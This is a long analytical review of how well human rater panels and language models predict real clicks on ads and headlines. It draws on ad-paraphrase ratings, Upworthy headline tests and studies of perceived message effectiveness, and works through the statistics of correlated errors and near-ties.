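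Pandita and colleagues also found that a study's results can look more certain than they are if the analysis ignores that each person rates many items. For the toxicity data, an analysis that treated each comment's raters as a separate group needed only 500 ratings, a fifth of what it needed when it accounted for the same people rating whole batches of comments. A thousand votes from twenty people contain less information than a thousand votes from a thousand people, because a rater who likes brackets will vote for them repeatedly.

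### Why shared tastes limit the gain

In the 60–40 example, a single rater matches the outcome 52% of the time, and the earlier formula limits a panel of any size to 60%. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows, provided that each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. Raters' errors about clicks are not independent. If they were, a panel of 1,001 such raters would match the outcome about 90% of the time.

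The two calculations differ because raters in the 60–40 example share preferences. When most of the population favours the text with the worse outcome, most raters are wrong together. The correlation between two raters' errors in that example is about 0.04, which a researcher comparing two people's answers would hardly notice. But a large panel averages out only the raters' individual errors, so the shared error remains.

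The variance of an average makes the limit visible. If each of *m* judges has error variance *v*, and every two judges' errors have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average error is

*v*(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*m*)

As *m* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, while the first does not change. Li and colleagues measured how large the first term can be, using a panel of 32 language models on three language-inference tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Averaging left between 34% and 44% of the variance in the models' errors, compared with the roughly 3% it would have left if the errors had been unrelated. The panel matched the spread of human answers about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would, and the researchers estimate that adding more models of the same kind would barely improve the match.

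In the study by Xu and colleagues, enlarging a human panel greatly improved its correlation with the average rating, while averaging several AI judges helped only modestly. The researchers suggest that the AI judges may be less independent of one another than the human raters. This favours human panels for learning what people think, but the study tested the human raters against other people's opinions, so a taste they all share would count as accurate even if it led them to mispredict clicks.

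Study design can correct some of the biases that raters share. Broukhim and colleagues found that raters tended to favour whichever answer came second. If every rater sees the texts in the same order, this bias always favours the same text, and adding raters doesn't reduce it. Shuffling the order, as the ad study did, lets the bias average out. A bias towards longer text is harder to remove, because length is part of the text every rater sees. Raters in the chatbot study gave longer answers higher scores, and raters in the ad study favoured longer ads and ads with brackets. If length or brackets attract raters more than they attract searchers, a larger panel will measure the raters' preference more precisely but won't correct for that difference.

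Ratings can be extremely repeatable without predicting anything outside the rating task. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about ads inside chatbot answers, reports that randomly chosen halves of its human data gave almost the same overall preferences, with reliabilities of 0.966 when the ads had no label and 0.975 when they did. Adding raters would therefore remove almost no sampling noise from those overall preferences, and the reliabilities don't show whether users would click.

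Ratings can be reliable in one setting and still not match preferences in another. In the study by Broukhim and colleagues, about nine people read each answer and about nine others heard it, and both groups were fairly reliable. Yet the readers and listeners preferred the same answer on only 53 of 100 prompts. Some of the disagreement came from near-ties, since the two groups agreed more often when preferences were strong. But the wording was identical, and the only planned difference was whether people read or heard the answers. A paid rater comparing two ads and a searcher glancing at one are in settings that differ at least as much.

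*Whose Gold?* (2026) found that different pools of raters disagree substantially about individual items, even when they rank whole AI models in a similar order. Adding raters from one pool brings the result closer to that pool's opinion, so it may be better to hire the extra raters from a second pool.

Li and colleagues tested a version of this idea with their language models. They started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members with less accurate models that made different mistakes. The new panels' errors were 25–56% more diverse, by the researchers' measure, and the panels' majority votes were more accurate on all four datasets, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

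## Why does the match stop near 60% when all ten raters agree?

Chance in the selection of raters has almost no effect when all ten agree, so something else must explain why their choice differs from the click model's in about 40% of pairs. The most likely reasons are errors in the click model and small differences between the two ads. The question raters were asked and the fact that they didn't see the search page probably matter too, though nobody has measured how much. Researchers could test each explanation, in most cases by running some of the ads and counting clicks.

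### Errors in the click model

Murakami and colleagues compared the raters with a prediction, so a panel could pick the ad that would really get more clicks and still count as wrong. Let *a* be the rate at which the preferred text has the higher true click-through rate (CTR), and let *m* be the rate at which the click model picks the text with the higher true CTR. If the raters' errors have nothing to do with the model's errors, then

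observed match = *a*·*m* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*)

The second term covers the pairs where both are wrong and therefore agree. Solving for *a* gives

*a* = ½ + (observed match − ½) / (2*m* − 1)

With an observed match of 60%, the raters would be right about real clicks 70% of the time if the model is right 75% of the time, and 83% of the time if the model is right 65% of the time. If the model is right only 60% of the time, the raters would have to be right every time. If the model is right less often than that, no rater accuracy fits the observed match, and the raters' errors must be related to the model's.

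Murakami and colleagues do not report *m*, so the best guide is how well other models order ads. An early one did badly. *Algorithmic Copywriting*, by Youngmann, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues, describes a model trained to rank the ads shown for the same search by CTR, using only simple properties of the text, such as reading difficulty, sentiment and the number of adjectives. The data covered about 114,000 health-related ads in Microsoft's search advertising from early 2019. The model's Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair, was 0.44, against 0.36 for ads in random order. Random order normally scores 0, so this scale is not the standard one. If it runs evenly from 0.36 for random order to 1 for perfect order, the model put roughly 56% of pairs in the right order. Some of its apparent errors may be noise in the CTRs, since an ad needed only 100 appearances to enter the data.

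The ranker also ranked whole groups of ads wrongly. It put ads written by people last, behind three sets of machine-written ones. In spring 2020, Youngmann and colleagues ran a small live test of machine-written ads that the ranker had placed above the human originals. One set got 28% fewer clicks than the human ads, another got about the same number, and only the third did better.

Newer models do better on a related task. *AdTEC* (Zhang, Sakai and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark in which a model predicts a Japanese search ad's quality score, from 0 to 100, using the ad text, search keywords and industry. The best model was trained on about 125,000 examples, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the true scores. The correlation was 0.03 for GPT-4, which had no such training.

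A correlation of this kind can be turned into a match rate. If two measures jointly follow a bell curve (a bivariate normal distribution) with correlation *ρ*, the chance that they put two randomly chosen ads in the same order is

½ + arcsin(*ρ*)/π

For a correlation of 0.48, this comes to 66%. The AdTEC score measures quality, not CTR, and the AdTEC ads come from different industries, which should make them easier to tell apart than two versions of the same title. CyberAgent's in-house click model may be better than the AdTEC models, but an *m* of 65% or less on paraphrases would not be surprising.

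Past CTRs also reflect more than wording. Dy points out in *Predicting Click-through Rates of Text Search Ads Using Handcrafted Features* that bidding for prime positions also affects whether people see an ad. If brands that write "Official Site" also tend to pay for the top slot, a model can learn to associate the phrase with clicks that the slot caused. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem at Meta by training on about 7 million pairs of ads that differed only in body text.

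If the raters and the click model make related errors, all these estimates of *a* are unreliable, and brackets are an obvious possible source of such errors. In 47% of the high-consensus pairs, only one text had brackets, and raters chose that text about 95% of the time. Suppose the same holds for unanimous pairs, that the click model favours the bracketed text in 74% of those cases, and that it agrees with the raters only by chance in all other pairs. The match rate would then be 60% even if nothing the raters liked affected real searchers, in which case the true *a* would be 50%. Length could have the same effect, since raters also favoured longer ads.

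Anyone with the pCTR scores could test for this by recalculating the match rate on pairs where both texts have brackets or neither does. If it dropped to about 50%, the whole match would depend on brackets, and only real clicks could show whether searchers care about them. Running both ads from a few hundred unanimous pairs would settle the larger question, because it would measure *a* and *m* directly. If the raters match real clicks in well over 60% of those pairs, predictor error is the main explanation.

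### Ads that are almost the same

Both ads in an AdParaphrase pair make the same offer, so they lack the kind of difference most likely to affect clicks. In one pair (translated from Japanese), the only change is from "Detached Homes for Sale" to "Residential Homes for Sale". In another, "Canterbury/Official Online Store" becomes "Official Online Store of Canterbury".

What an ad offers appears to matter much more than small changes in its wording. Youngmann and colleagues found that ads mentioning a discount, deal or coupon had a CTR 48.5% above the average for ads shown for the same search, and that ads mentioning delivery, shipping or payment were 35.7% above it. Advertisers who offer discounts may differ in other ways, so these gaps may not be due entirely to the text, but they are large compared with what one would expect from moving the word "official".

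If most pairs are effectively ties, a match rate of 60% is compatible with very good judgment. Suppose wording makes a real difference in a quarter of the unanimous pairs and raters choose correctly in 90% of those. In the remaining three-quarters, the click model's preference for one text is as good as random. The match rate is then

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 60%

Here the raters and the model disagree on 40% of pairs, but following the raters would lose any clicks on only 2.5% of all pairs, or one in sixteen of the apparent mistakes.

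Click counts can also rank two ads wrongly when their true click-through rates (CTRs) are close. Jiang and colleagues required at least 2,000 appearances for each ad in their training data. If one ad has a true CTR of 2.0% and another 2.2%, the better ad will be ahead only about 67% of the time after 2,000 appearances each. A panel that always picked the better ad would therefore match the recorded clicks in only about 67% of such pairs. Getting the order right 95% of the time would take about 28,000 appearances of each ad.

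If near-ties are the explanation, the match rate should be about 50% for pairs with nearly equal pCTR and rise steeply as the gap widens. A match rate that stayed near 60% even at wide gaps would count against this explanation.

### "More attractive" is not "more likely to get my click"

Raters in the ad study chose the more attractive text, and the urge to click was only one of several factors to consider. In *LLMAdBench*, the same people judged both attractiveness and the urge to click for the same pairs, which shows how much the two judgments can differ.

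The researchers matched each of 258 chatbot conversations with an ad and made four versions, with the ad before the chatbot's answer, early in it, late in it or after it. One person judged each pair of versions on six questions, including which version they preferred overall, which made the ad easier to notice, and which ad they would be more likely to click if they had to click one.

Excluding ties, the same version won on both the click question and the overall question in 75% of pairs when the ad had no label, and in 79% when it was labeled "Sponsored". So even if stated click choices always matched real clicks, overall preferences would match real clicks in only 75–79% of pairs. The version preferred overall was also the one chosen as reading more naturally in 97% of pairs.

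Visibility explains part of the difference. People usually liked the version with the more noticeable ad less (it won the overall vote in only 30% of the unlabelled pairs), but they said they would be more likely to click an ad that was easier to notice. The researchers fitted a model that predicts the click choice from the other two answers. For unlabelled ads, its coefficients are 1.93 for overall preference and 1.24 for visibility. These imply that, again leaving out ties, people choose to click the ad in the preferred version about 96% of the time when it is also the more noticeable ad, and about 67% of the time when the other ad is more noticeable.

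People preferred an unlabelled ad late in the answer, but were more likely to say they would click it if it came after the answer. When the ad was labelled, placing it after the answer ranked first for both preference and stated willingness to click.

These click choices are stated rather than observed, and moving an ad changes its visibility far more than rewording it does. The 75% also comes from single judgments, and answers to the two questions might match more often when panels are unanimous. Still, *LLMAdBench* makes it plausible that asking about attractiveness reduces accuracy somewhat, especially for ads that get clicks by standing out.

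Another problem with a broad word such as "attractive" is that people may reward features they would never mention. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how important seven qualities of AI answers were to them, such as being factual or creative, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. The survey had not asked about length, but of the twelve text features tested, length had the strongest association with ratings among answers to the same prompt, at 5.6 points per standard deviation. Lists and headings were associated with another 1.9 points per standard deviation.

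People who cared more about a quality did not, on average, give more weight to the text feature the researchers used to represent it. The average effect was 0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.08. The researchers' explanation is that the chosen features were mostly poor measures of what readers perceived. For instance, how factual and informative an answer seemed depended on its length and hardly at all on the number of names and figures in it. People who cared about a quality did give higher ratings to models that other participants saw as strong on it, which suggests that they knew what they wanted.

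Chen and colleagues studied only ratings, so their results don't show that clicks depend on different features. But the results suggest how a rater sincerely trying to choose the more attractive ad could in effect choose the longer one. If searchers who skim a page respond less to length, votes and clicks will differ even when raters report their preferences accurately.

In an inexpensive experiment, one panel could choose the more attractive ad in each pair and another panel the ad they would click, with everything else the same. If the second panel matched the click data more often, the question raters were asked would be a cause of the mismatch. The experiment could also ask about each of the six criteria in the ad study's instructions separately, to find out which one predicts clicks best.

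### No search and no rival ads

Search ads appear in response to a query, but the raters weren't shown one. Someone who typed "cheap hotel Kumamoto" may notice the ad that opens with "Cheap" before the rewrite that ends with "[Affordable]", while someone comparing areas of the city may not care about either word. Models in the AdTEC benchmark receive the keywords and industry as well as the text, which is more information than the raters had. If CyberAgent's click model also uses the keyword, that will explain some of its disagreements with the raters.

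The raters also saw each ad beside one near-copy, while a searcher sees it among competitors. Over three months, each search in Youngmann and colleagues' data brought up an average of 14 different ads, though not all at once. The competing ads could matter a great deal for brackets, because a bracketed ad stands out beside a single plain one, but much less on a page where two of the other four ads also have brackets. In a test sample that Murakami and colleagues used for a later experiment, about 40% of the original ads had brackets.

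Most crowdworkers comparing titles for detached houses are not about to buy one. Finding raters who resemble the searchers might help, but knowing more about the individual did little to improve predictions in Chen and colleagues' data. Personal information improved accuracy in predicting which chatbot answers someone would rate higher by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model improved it by 1.11 points. Each person had only about six conversations, too few to learn individual tastes, and chatbot answers are very different from ads, so this is only weak evidence for trying to recreate the searcher's situation before spending money on a more representative panel.

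Researchers could show raters a mock results page with a search at the top and rival ads around the two versions. Adding the search and the rival ads separately would show which matters. Mita and colleagues showed their raters the keyword but had no comparison group without it.

### Wanting one thing and clicking another

The explanations so far attribute the gap to mistakes or missing information, but inconsistent preferences could produce it without either. In the model by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, a user has an impulsive side and a forward-looking side, whose preferences can differ. A paid rater has time to think and gets nothing from the ad, so the vote probably reflects the forward-looking side. A click is quick and free, so the impulsive side can often make that choice alone. Raters could therefore report with perfect accuracy which ad people want to see, and searchers could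 still click the other one.

More raters wouldn't help, because there would be no random error to average out. Better instructions might not help either. People asked which ad they would click may answer with their long-term interests in mind, just as people asked what they will eat next week tend to name healthier food than they end up eating.

To explain the whole gap, however, impulse would have to override considered judgment in 40% of unanimous pairs. That is hard to believe when both titles advertise the same online store. Inconsistent preferences require something tempting, such as a headline that withholds the answer, and this is unlikely to separate two ads that must say the same thing.

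Raters and searchers may respond differently to emotion. When a classifier labelled only one ad in a high-consensus pair as joyful, raters preferred the other ad about two times in three. Youngmann and colleagues found that health ads with strongly positive or strongly negative wording tended to have higher CTRs (a correlation of 0.62), as did ads with more exciting wording (0.72). But the Japanese raters also favoured ads that expressed anticipation, so they don't seem to have simply preferred calm wording. The health ads also differed in much more than tone, and the correlations are surprisingly high given how poorly the same study's ranker ordered ads from their text.

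If impulsive clicking explains the disagreements, ads that raters reject but searchers click should be more urgent, vaguer or more sensational than the ads they beat. People who click them should also leave sooner and buy less often. If click-model errors or near-ties are responsible instead, there is no reason to expect people to regret their clicks.

### What a 60% match means as a correlation

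The 60% figure may be too high or too low by around four to six points because of chance, and repeating the study on new pairs would narrow that range.

It is also easy to misjudge how strong a relationship 60% represents, because the figure covers only the pairs with the most lopsided votes. The bell-curve formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that the strength of people's preference within a pair and the difference in predicted clicks both follow bell curves centred on zero, with correlation *ρ*. If the match rate were 60% across all pairs, *ρ* would be 0.31. (The figure of 0.2 given earlier for the same match rate treats every pair as a simple win or loss, while 0.31 takes account of how large the differences are.)

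Unanimous pairs are a few per cent of the dataset, and a preference at least two standard deviations from an even split occurs in about 5% of cases on a bell curve. For pairs in which the preference is *x* standard deviations from even, the match rate is

Φ(*xρ* / √(1 − *ρ*²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the match rate is 60% at two standard deviations, *ρ* is only about 0.13. The table compares the two cases.

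| Pairs | Match rate if *ρ* = 0.13 | Match rate if *ρ* = 0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 54% | 60% |
| Preference 1 standard deviation from even | 55% | 63% |
| Preference 2 standard deviations from even | 60% | 74% |
| Preference 3 standard deviations from even | 65% | 84% |

The column for 0.13 fits the ad study better, and it implies that raters' choices would match pCTR in only about 54% of all pairs.

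The same model improves on the earlier estimates of how often unanimous raters are right about real clicks. Those estimates assumed that the raters' errors and the click model's errors were unrelated, but they tend to coincide, even without a shared bias toward brackets, because both are most likely to be wrong when the two true CTRs are nearly equal. The next table accounts for this, taking the observed match as 60% at two standard deviations and assuming that raters and the click model are related only because both partly track true CTR.

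| Click model picks the true winner in | Raters right, if errors are unrelated | Raters right, allowing for near-ties |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of pairs | 70% | 64% |
| 65% of pairs | 83% | 72% |
| 60% of pairs | 100% | 81% |

If the click model is right 65% of the time, unanimous raters would pick the ad with more real clicks about 72% of the time. That figure would be lower, possibly 50%, if the raters' choices and the model's predictions both favor brackets or a certain length.

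The measured curve ends near 60% because the panel had only ten raters, so it could not record stronger agreement than ten out of ten. Murakami and colleagues suggest that 60% may be an upper limit, but in the calculation the match rate keeps rising as preferences get stronger, even with *ρ* at 0.13. Pairs on which fifty raters all agreed would be rarer and have stronger preferences, so their match rate would probably be higher. The curve comes from one set of Japanese paraphrases scored by one company's model, and it would also change with a more accurate click model or with ads that differ in what they offer.

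## How much of the outcome can be predicted from the text at all?

Even when raters are unanimous, their choice matches predicted clicks only 60% of the time. Wording may have so little effect on clicks that nobody could do much better, or it may matter in ways that raters miss. Headline tests can help distinguish these explanations. A publisher shows randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same article and counts the clicks. Researchers then train a model on some of the tests and check how often it picks the winner in the others. If differences in clicks were mostly noise, the model would do little better than chance.

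The text of a headline contains a strong signal about clicks. Models trained on past clicks picked the better of two clearly different headlines about 87% of the time, while people who chose the catchier headline in comparable pairs were right about half the time.

### The Upworthy tests

Upworthy, an American media site, tested headlines from early 2013 to April 2015. Its editors wrote several headlines for an article, chose the most promising and showed each visitor one of them at random. The public Upworthy Research Archive records how many people saw and clicked each version, but nothing about individual visitors. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reports 32,487 tests, in which each version averaged about 3,600 views and 54 clicks, a click-through rate of 1.5%.

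In one test, the headline "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" had a click-through rate of 1.20%. The rival headline, "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?", had a rate of 0.27%.

In June 2024, the team that maintains the archive reported systematic problems with the randomisation in 22% of the tests. The team discourages researchers from using tests from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014 to confirm a hypothesis, although it found that these problems did not materially affect the findings of six earlier studies.

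*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) excludes every test from the faulty period. In 67% of the 4,305 later tests it uses for evaluation, at least two headlines had CTRs that differed significantly at the 5% level. If all the headlines in a test were equally appealing, chance would produce such a pair in only about a fifth of four-headline tests. So the click counts alone suggest that headlines often differ in appeal.

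### Asking a model and training it on clicks

Jung and An trained their models on tests from before October 2014 and evaluated them on later ones. From each later test with a significant difference, they took the pair of headlines with the clearest difference, which gave 2,892 pairs. Both headlines in a pair had the same image and opening paragraph.

Qwen3-8B is an open language model with about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. When asked which headline it would click on while scrolling through a social media feed, it picked the winner in 53.7% of pairs. It was then trained on the clicks from 7,537 earlier sets of headlines, reading the competing headlines together and learning to match each one's share of the click rates. After this training, it picked the winner in 86.5% of the later pairs.

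Another version learned from the raw counts of views and clicks. It gives each headline a score, ℓ, and each article a level of appeal, α, and predicts

click rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + ℓ))

All the headlines for an article share the same α, so a dull headline doesn't score higher because its story is gripping. This version was right on 87.4% of pairs, 0.9 percentage points more than the first version, but the difference could be due to chance (95% interval −0.2 to 2.0).

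| Model | Pairs in which it picked the winner |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline had the higher CTR | 57.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked which headline had the higher CTR | 72.1% |
| Simple classifier trained on past winners | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on click counts | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on click shares | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on click counts | 87.4% |

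Model size doesn't explain the difference, because the trained 0.6B model beat Opus 5.5, a far more capable general model, by 11 points. Better prompting didn't help much. With more reasoning and a majority vote over five attempts, Opus reached 73.7% on a subset of 600 pairs, level with the simple classifier. Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved from 62.8% to 71.2% when each question came with ten similar pairs and their winners, but it was still far behind the trained models.

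Jung and An left the 8B model unchanged and fitted a simple classifier to its internal representation of the headlines. The classifier picked the winner in 81.3% of pairs. Much of the information that separates winning headlines from losing ones was therefore already in the model before any training on clicks, but asking the model a question brought out very little of it.

Upworthy published only the winning headlines, so a model might have memorised some of them. Jung and An gave the untrained 8B model the first half of each of 600 headlines. It completed only one exactly and recalled winners no better than losers. This check would miss subtler kinds of memory, and they did not run it on the Claude models. But memory of the winners would also have raised the scores of the models that were only prompted.

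### The mistake about question marks

Part of the gap comes from features that models misjudge when simply asked to pick a headline. The clearest example is the question mark. When only one headline in a pair had one, that headline usually lost (the correlation between having the question mark and winning was −0.174). The 8B model chose the question headline more often than its rival, both when asked which headline it would click (+0.075) and when asked which had the higher CTR (+0.101). After training on past winners, its correlation on the first question was −0.165, close to the −0.174 for actual wins.

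Random errors would shrink a correlation towards zero but wouldn't reverse its sign, so the untrained model's bias towards questions is a systematic mistake. Opus 5.5 had a milder form of this bias: its correlation had the right sign but less than half the strength (−0.072). Jung and An compared Opus with a classifier they had deliberately made equally inaccurate, and the classifier still selected against question marks more strongly. They devised this test after seeing the correlations, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparisons. Both Opus and the untrained 8B model chose the Batman headline, the loser in the example above.

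Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, studied the same feature in 417 Upworthy tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not. According to Jung and An, uncorrected model answers in that study recovered 39% of the real effect. Question headlines also differ in other ways from the headlines they were tested against, so neither study shows that deleting a question mark would bring more clicks.

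Jung and An suggest that the models they asked reproduce what people say they like rather than what they click. That is plausible, since a headline phrased as a question can sound engaging to someone judging it. But the study had no human raters, so it can't show that people make the same mistake.

### What happens when people pick the winner

Ye and colleagues ran two online surveys in which respondents saw 20 pairs of Upworthy headlines and chose the catchier one in each. Most of the pairs in the first survey and all of those in the second had significantly different CTRs. The 202 people in the first survey picked the headline with the higher CTR 45.2% of the time, and the 339 in the second did so 51.6% of the time. Frequent news readers did no better than people who never read the news.

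Ye and colleagues conclude that neither result differs significantly from chance. But if all 8,380 answers were independent, the first result would be significantly below 50%, and the two surveys would differ too much to be measuring the same accuracy. Accuracy probably depended heavily on which pairs people saw, so the true figure is less certain than the number of answers suggests. Even so, the survey estimates would have to be extremely wrong for people's true accuracy to be anywhere near the 83–87% that trained models reach on similar pairs.

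A larger panel probably wouldn't help, because adding raters doesn't improve accuracy when single raters do no better than chance. The respondents also had a harder task than the trained models, because they were judging for an audience of about ten years earlier and had never seen the results of other tests. They may have done poorly partly because they lacked knowledge of Upworthy's readers that can be learned from thousands of past tests.

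Professional experience doesn't seem to substitute for that data. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, asked 15 people with at least two years' experience of A/B testing to predict the winners of 50 web page tests. All had significant results, and each version had won half of them. The practitioners were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50. They did no better on the predictions they felt most confident about.

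Yet these practitioners agreed with one another far more than the ad raters did, with an average kappa of 0.53 between pairs. Their errors overlapped so much that Dooskin estimates the 15 of them were equivalent to fewer than two independent judges. With only 50 tests, the majority vote's accuracy has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and Dooskin's company sells software that predicts such tests, so the comparison needs to be repeated elsewhere. Dooskin also cites a survey by Ron Kohavi, a specialist in online experiments, in which more than 200 practitioners predicted the results of eight real tests. They got 2.3 right on average, and none reached the six needed to win a prize.

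### Close calls and clear winners

Jung and An's 87% applies only to pairs with clearly different click rates. A publisher must choose among all the headlines, including those that are almost equally good. Top-1 accuracy measures this harder task as the share of tests in which the headline a model ranks first also has the highest recorded CTR. The model trained on click counts had a top-1 accuracy of 47.0%, compared with 25.1% by chance. As with the ads, random variation in the click counts lowers this figure, because the headline with the highest recorded CTR isn't always the best one.

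The gap between the two measures explains why two studies of the same archive can sound so different. Ye and colleagues conclude that language models cannot replace headline tests. In their evaluation, GPT-4 picked the top headline in 37.9% of tests when simply asked. A simple regression on OpenAI's numerical representations of the headlines managed 46.3%, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters managed 46.9% after training on clicks. Jung and An trained Qwen3-8B with a similar method. It had a top-1 accuracy of 43.4%, which sounds poor, but picked the winner in 82.7% of the clearly different pairs. (The top-1 figures aren't exactly comparable. Ye and colleagues give chance as 33%, although the number of headlines per test in their full dataset implies about 25%.)

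Imperfect predictions can still make a live test more efficient. LOLA, Ye and colleagues' method, treats a model's prediction as a small amount of earlier traffic. A predicted CTR of 1%, for example, can count as 10 clicks from 1,000 views. The system then sends visitors towards the headlines that look best and updates its estimates as real clicks arrive. In simulations on the archive, LOLA brought 8–9% more clicks than a standard A/B test when little traffic was available. With more traffic, the gain fell to 4–5%, because the real clicks mattered more than the prediction.

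Maiorano (2026), in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, examined whether simulated readers improve predictions of the winning headline, using only tests in which one headline had clearly beaten all its rivals. A language model scored each headline either 30 times as a generic reader or three times as each of ten invented people with different demographic backgrounds. On 188 tests, GPT-4.1 picked the winner 61.7% of the time as a generic reader and 42.0% as the panel of personas. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figures were 54.8% and 39.1%.

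The generic reader stayed ahead by 22 and 11 points when Maiorano removed tests from the period with faulty randomisation. The result may not hold for other audiences, since the personas did better in a less controlled comparison of Reddit titles (40.3% against 30.2%). The study also doesn't show why the personas did worse on headlines. Maiorano, who has a commercial interest in tools that simulate audiences, tested only one set of ten personas. The results are weak evidence about the value of recruiting ten different kinds of real people.

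### Other things people do

The text predicts some kinds of behaviour much better than others. Jung and An repeated their comparison on three tasks. The first was to pick which news article a reader clicked from a list of up to five on Microsoft's MSN. The second was to pick which of two videos a viewer watched for longer on the Chinese video app Kuaishou. The third was to say whether a video on another Chinese platform was in the top or bottom quarter for likes per view.

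| What the model predicted, and from what | Chance | Claude Sonnet, asked | 8B model, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| News click, from headlines | 22% | 28.7% | 31.0% |
| News click, from headlines and reading history | 22% | 38.1% | 40.2% |
| Watch time, from captions | 50% | 53.5% | 55.9% |
| Watch time, from captions and viewing history | 50% | 59.4% | 56.1% |
| Likes, from title and category | 50% | 60.6% | 71.8% |
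| Likes, with descriptions of four frames added | 50% | 61.7% | 79.1% |

For news, knowing what the reader had clicked before raised both models' scores by about nine points, far more than training did. The trained model's small lead disappeared on 3,000 new lists, where it scored 38.1% against Sonnet's 38.6%. An Upworthy test averages over thousands of visitors, so individual tastes largely cancel out. Predicting one person's click is a different problem because much of the information needed isn't in the headline.

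Captions barely predicted watch time. This comparison was the best controlled of the three, because the app inserted the videos at random and showed both videos in a pair to the same viewer on the same day.

Training clearly helped predict likes, although a model that used only video length scored 68.6%. When Jung and An matched the videos for length, the trained model beat the length-only model by 15 points, so it had learned more than length. On 200 new videos with frame descriptions, the trained model scored 78% and Sonnet scored 58%. Both the news and the likes data come from platforms that choose what each user sees, so the outcomes partly reflect those choices.

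Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap for longer texts in a study of question-and-answer sites that treats votes as a sign of engagement. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. Four language models ranked real answers to the same question, and the average correlation between a model's ranking and the votes ranged from −0.13 to 0.18. A small predictor that used scores for each answer's logic, emotion and expression reached 0.36.

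The researchers also had language models write answers aimed at four levels of popularity. The models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation when aiming for higher levels. In real answers, explicit reasoning was weakly associated with fewer votes, while emotion and memorable expression were associated with more. A predictor trained on the AI answers ranked other AI answers almost perfectly by intended popularity (correlation 0.95), but its rankings of real answers were almost unrelated to votes (−0.07).

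In 134 comparisons between an AI answer and a real one, 100 students chose which they would rather like or endorse. The majority preferred the AI answer in 60.4% of comparisons. This rose to 67.4% of 132 comparisons when the researchers first rewrote over-explained passages in the AI answers. The students usually recognised the real answer as the more human one but still preferred the AI answer.

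These percentages show how often AI answers beat human ones, so they are not match rates. Nobody posted the AI answers on the sites, so the number of votes they would have received is unknown. The study still shows that a text can win a side-by-side comparison while lacking the features associated with votes on real answers.

### From headlines to near-identical ads

The Upworthy results make it more plausible that ad raters miss a real signal, but they don't show how large that signal is. Two headlines for the same article can reveal different facts, promise different things or set a different tone. For example, the Batman headline names the superhero and the winning one doesn't. The AdParaphrase pairs exclude most such differences by design.

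The studies also chose their pairs differently. Jung and An kept pairs with a large difference in clicks. At Upworthy's average traffic, a headline needed nearly 50% more clicks than its rival for the difference to be statistically significant. Murakami and colleagues grouped their ads by how strongly raters agreed, regardless of the difference in predicted clicks. Selecting pairs with a large difference in clicks removes close calls and makes any reasonable predictor look more accurate, so the 87% and 60% figures cannot be compared directly.

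Even within Jung and An's clear pairs, accuracy rose with the gap in CTR. The trained 0.6B model was right on 79.8% of pairs in the third with the smallest gaps and 87.1% in the third with the largest. Accuracy could be far lower at much smaller gaps. If a predictor's errors follow a bell curve and it is right on 87% of pairs at one gap, it would be right on only about 59% at a fifth of that gap. This calculation somewhat overstates the drop, because when two texts are nearly identical, errors about their shared words would cancel out.

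The audiences differ too. Upworthy's readers were browsing and clicked out of curiosity, while people who see search ads are already looking for something. A model trained on what intrigued American social media users in 2014 may be no use for predicting how brackets affect clicks on Japanese ads.

Answering this question for ads would require the same kind of experiment. An advertiser could randomize which version viewers see in each of several thousand paraphrase pairs, train a model on most of the results and test it on the rest. If the model picked the winner in 75% of pairs and raters did so in 60%, the raters would be missing something in the wording. If neither did better than 60%, even on pairs with enough views to measure the difference reliably, then little of the outcome can probably be predicted from wording alone.

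## Do ratings predict behaviour better outside advertising?

Outside advertising, people's judgments of a text usually predict its effects just as poorly. The longest debate about this is in public health, where campaigns often choose anti-smoking messages by asking people how convincing the messages are. Studies of political messages, coding assistants and social media feeds raise similar doubts. Ratings predict outcomes better when one alternative is plainly worse than the other. Surveys also predict better when they ask people about their own attitudes and plans instead of asking them to judge the text.

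### Messages that people judge persuasive

Health campaigners can rarely wait to see which of two messages makes more people give up smoking, so they ask a sample of the audience how persuasive, convincing or effective each message is, and run the one with the higher score. Researchers call this score perceived message effectiveness. Actual effectiveness is the change a message causes in attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

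Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher at Northwestern University, checked how often this procedure picks the more effective message. His 2018 review, *Message pretesting using assessments of expected or perceived persuasiveness*, covered 151 pairs of messages for which earlier studies had measured both perceived and actual effectiveness. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of pairs, which was not significantly different from chance.

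The ratings may still have some predictive value. With 151 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the true match rate could be anywhere from 50% to 66%, which includes the 60% for unanimous ad raters. But the review also reports that, across 35 studies, the average correlation between messages' ranking by rating and their ranking by effect was −0.05, which suggests no relationship at all. A study with many messages contributes many pairs but only one correlation, so a few large studies may explain why the match rate was eight points above 50%.

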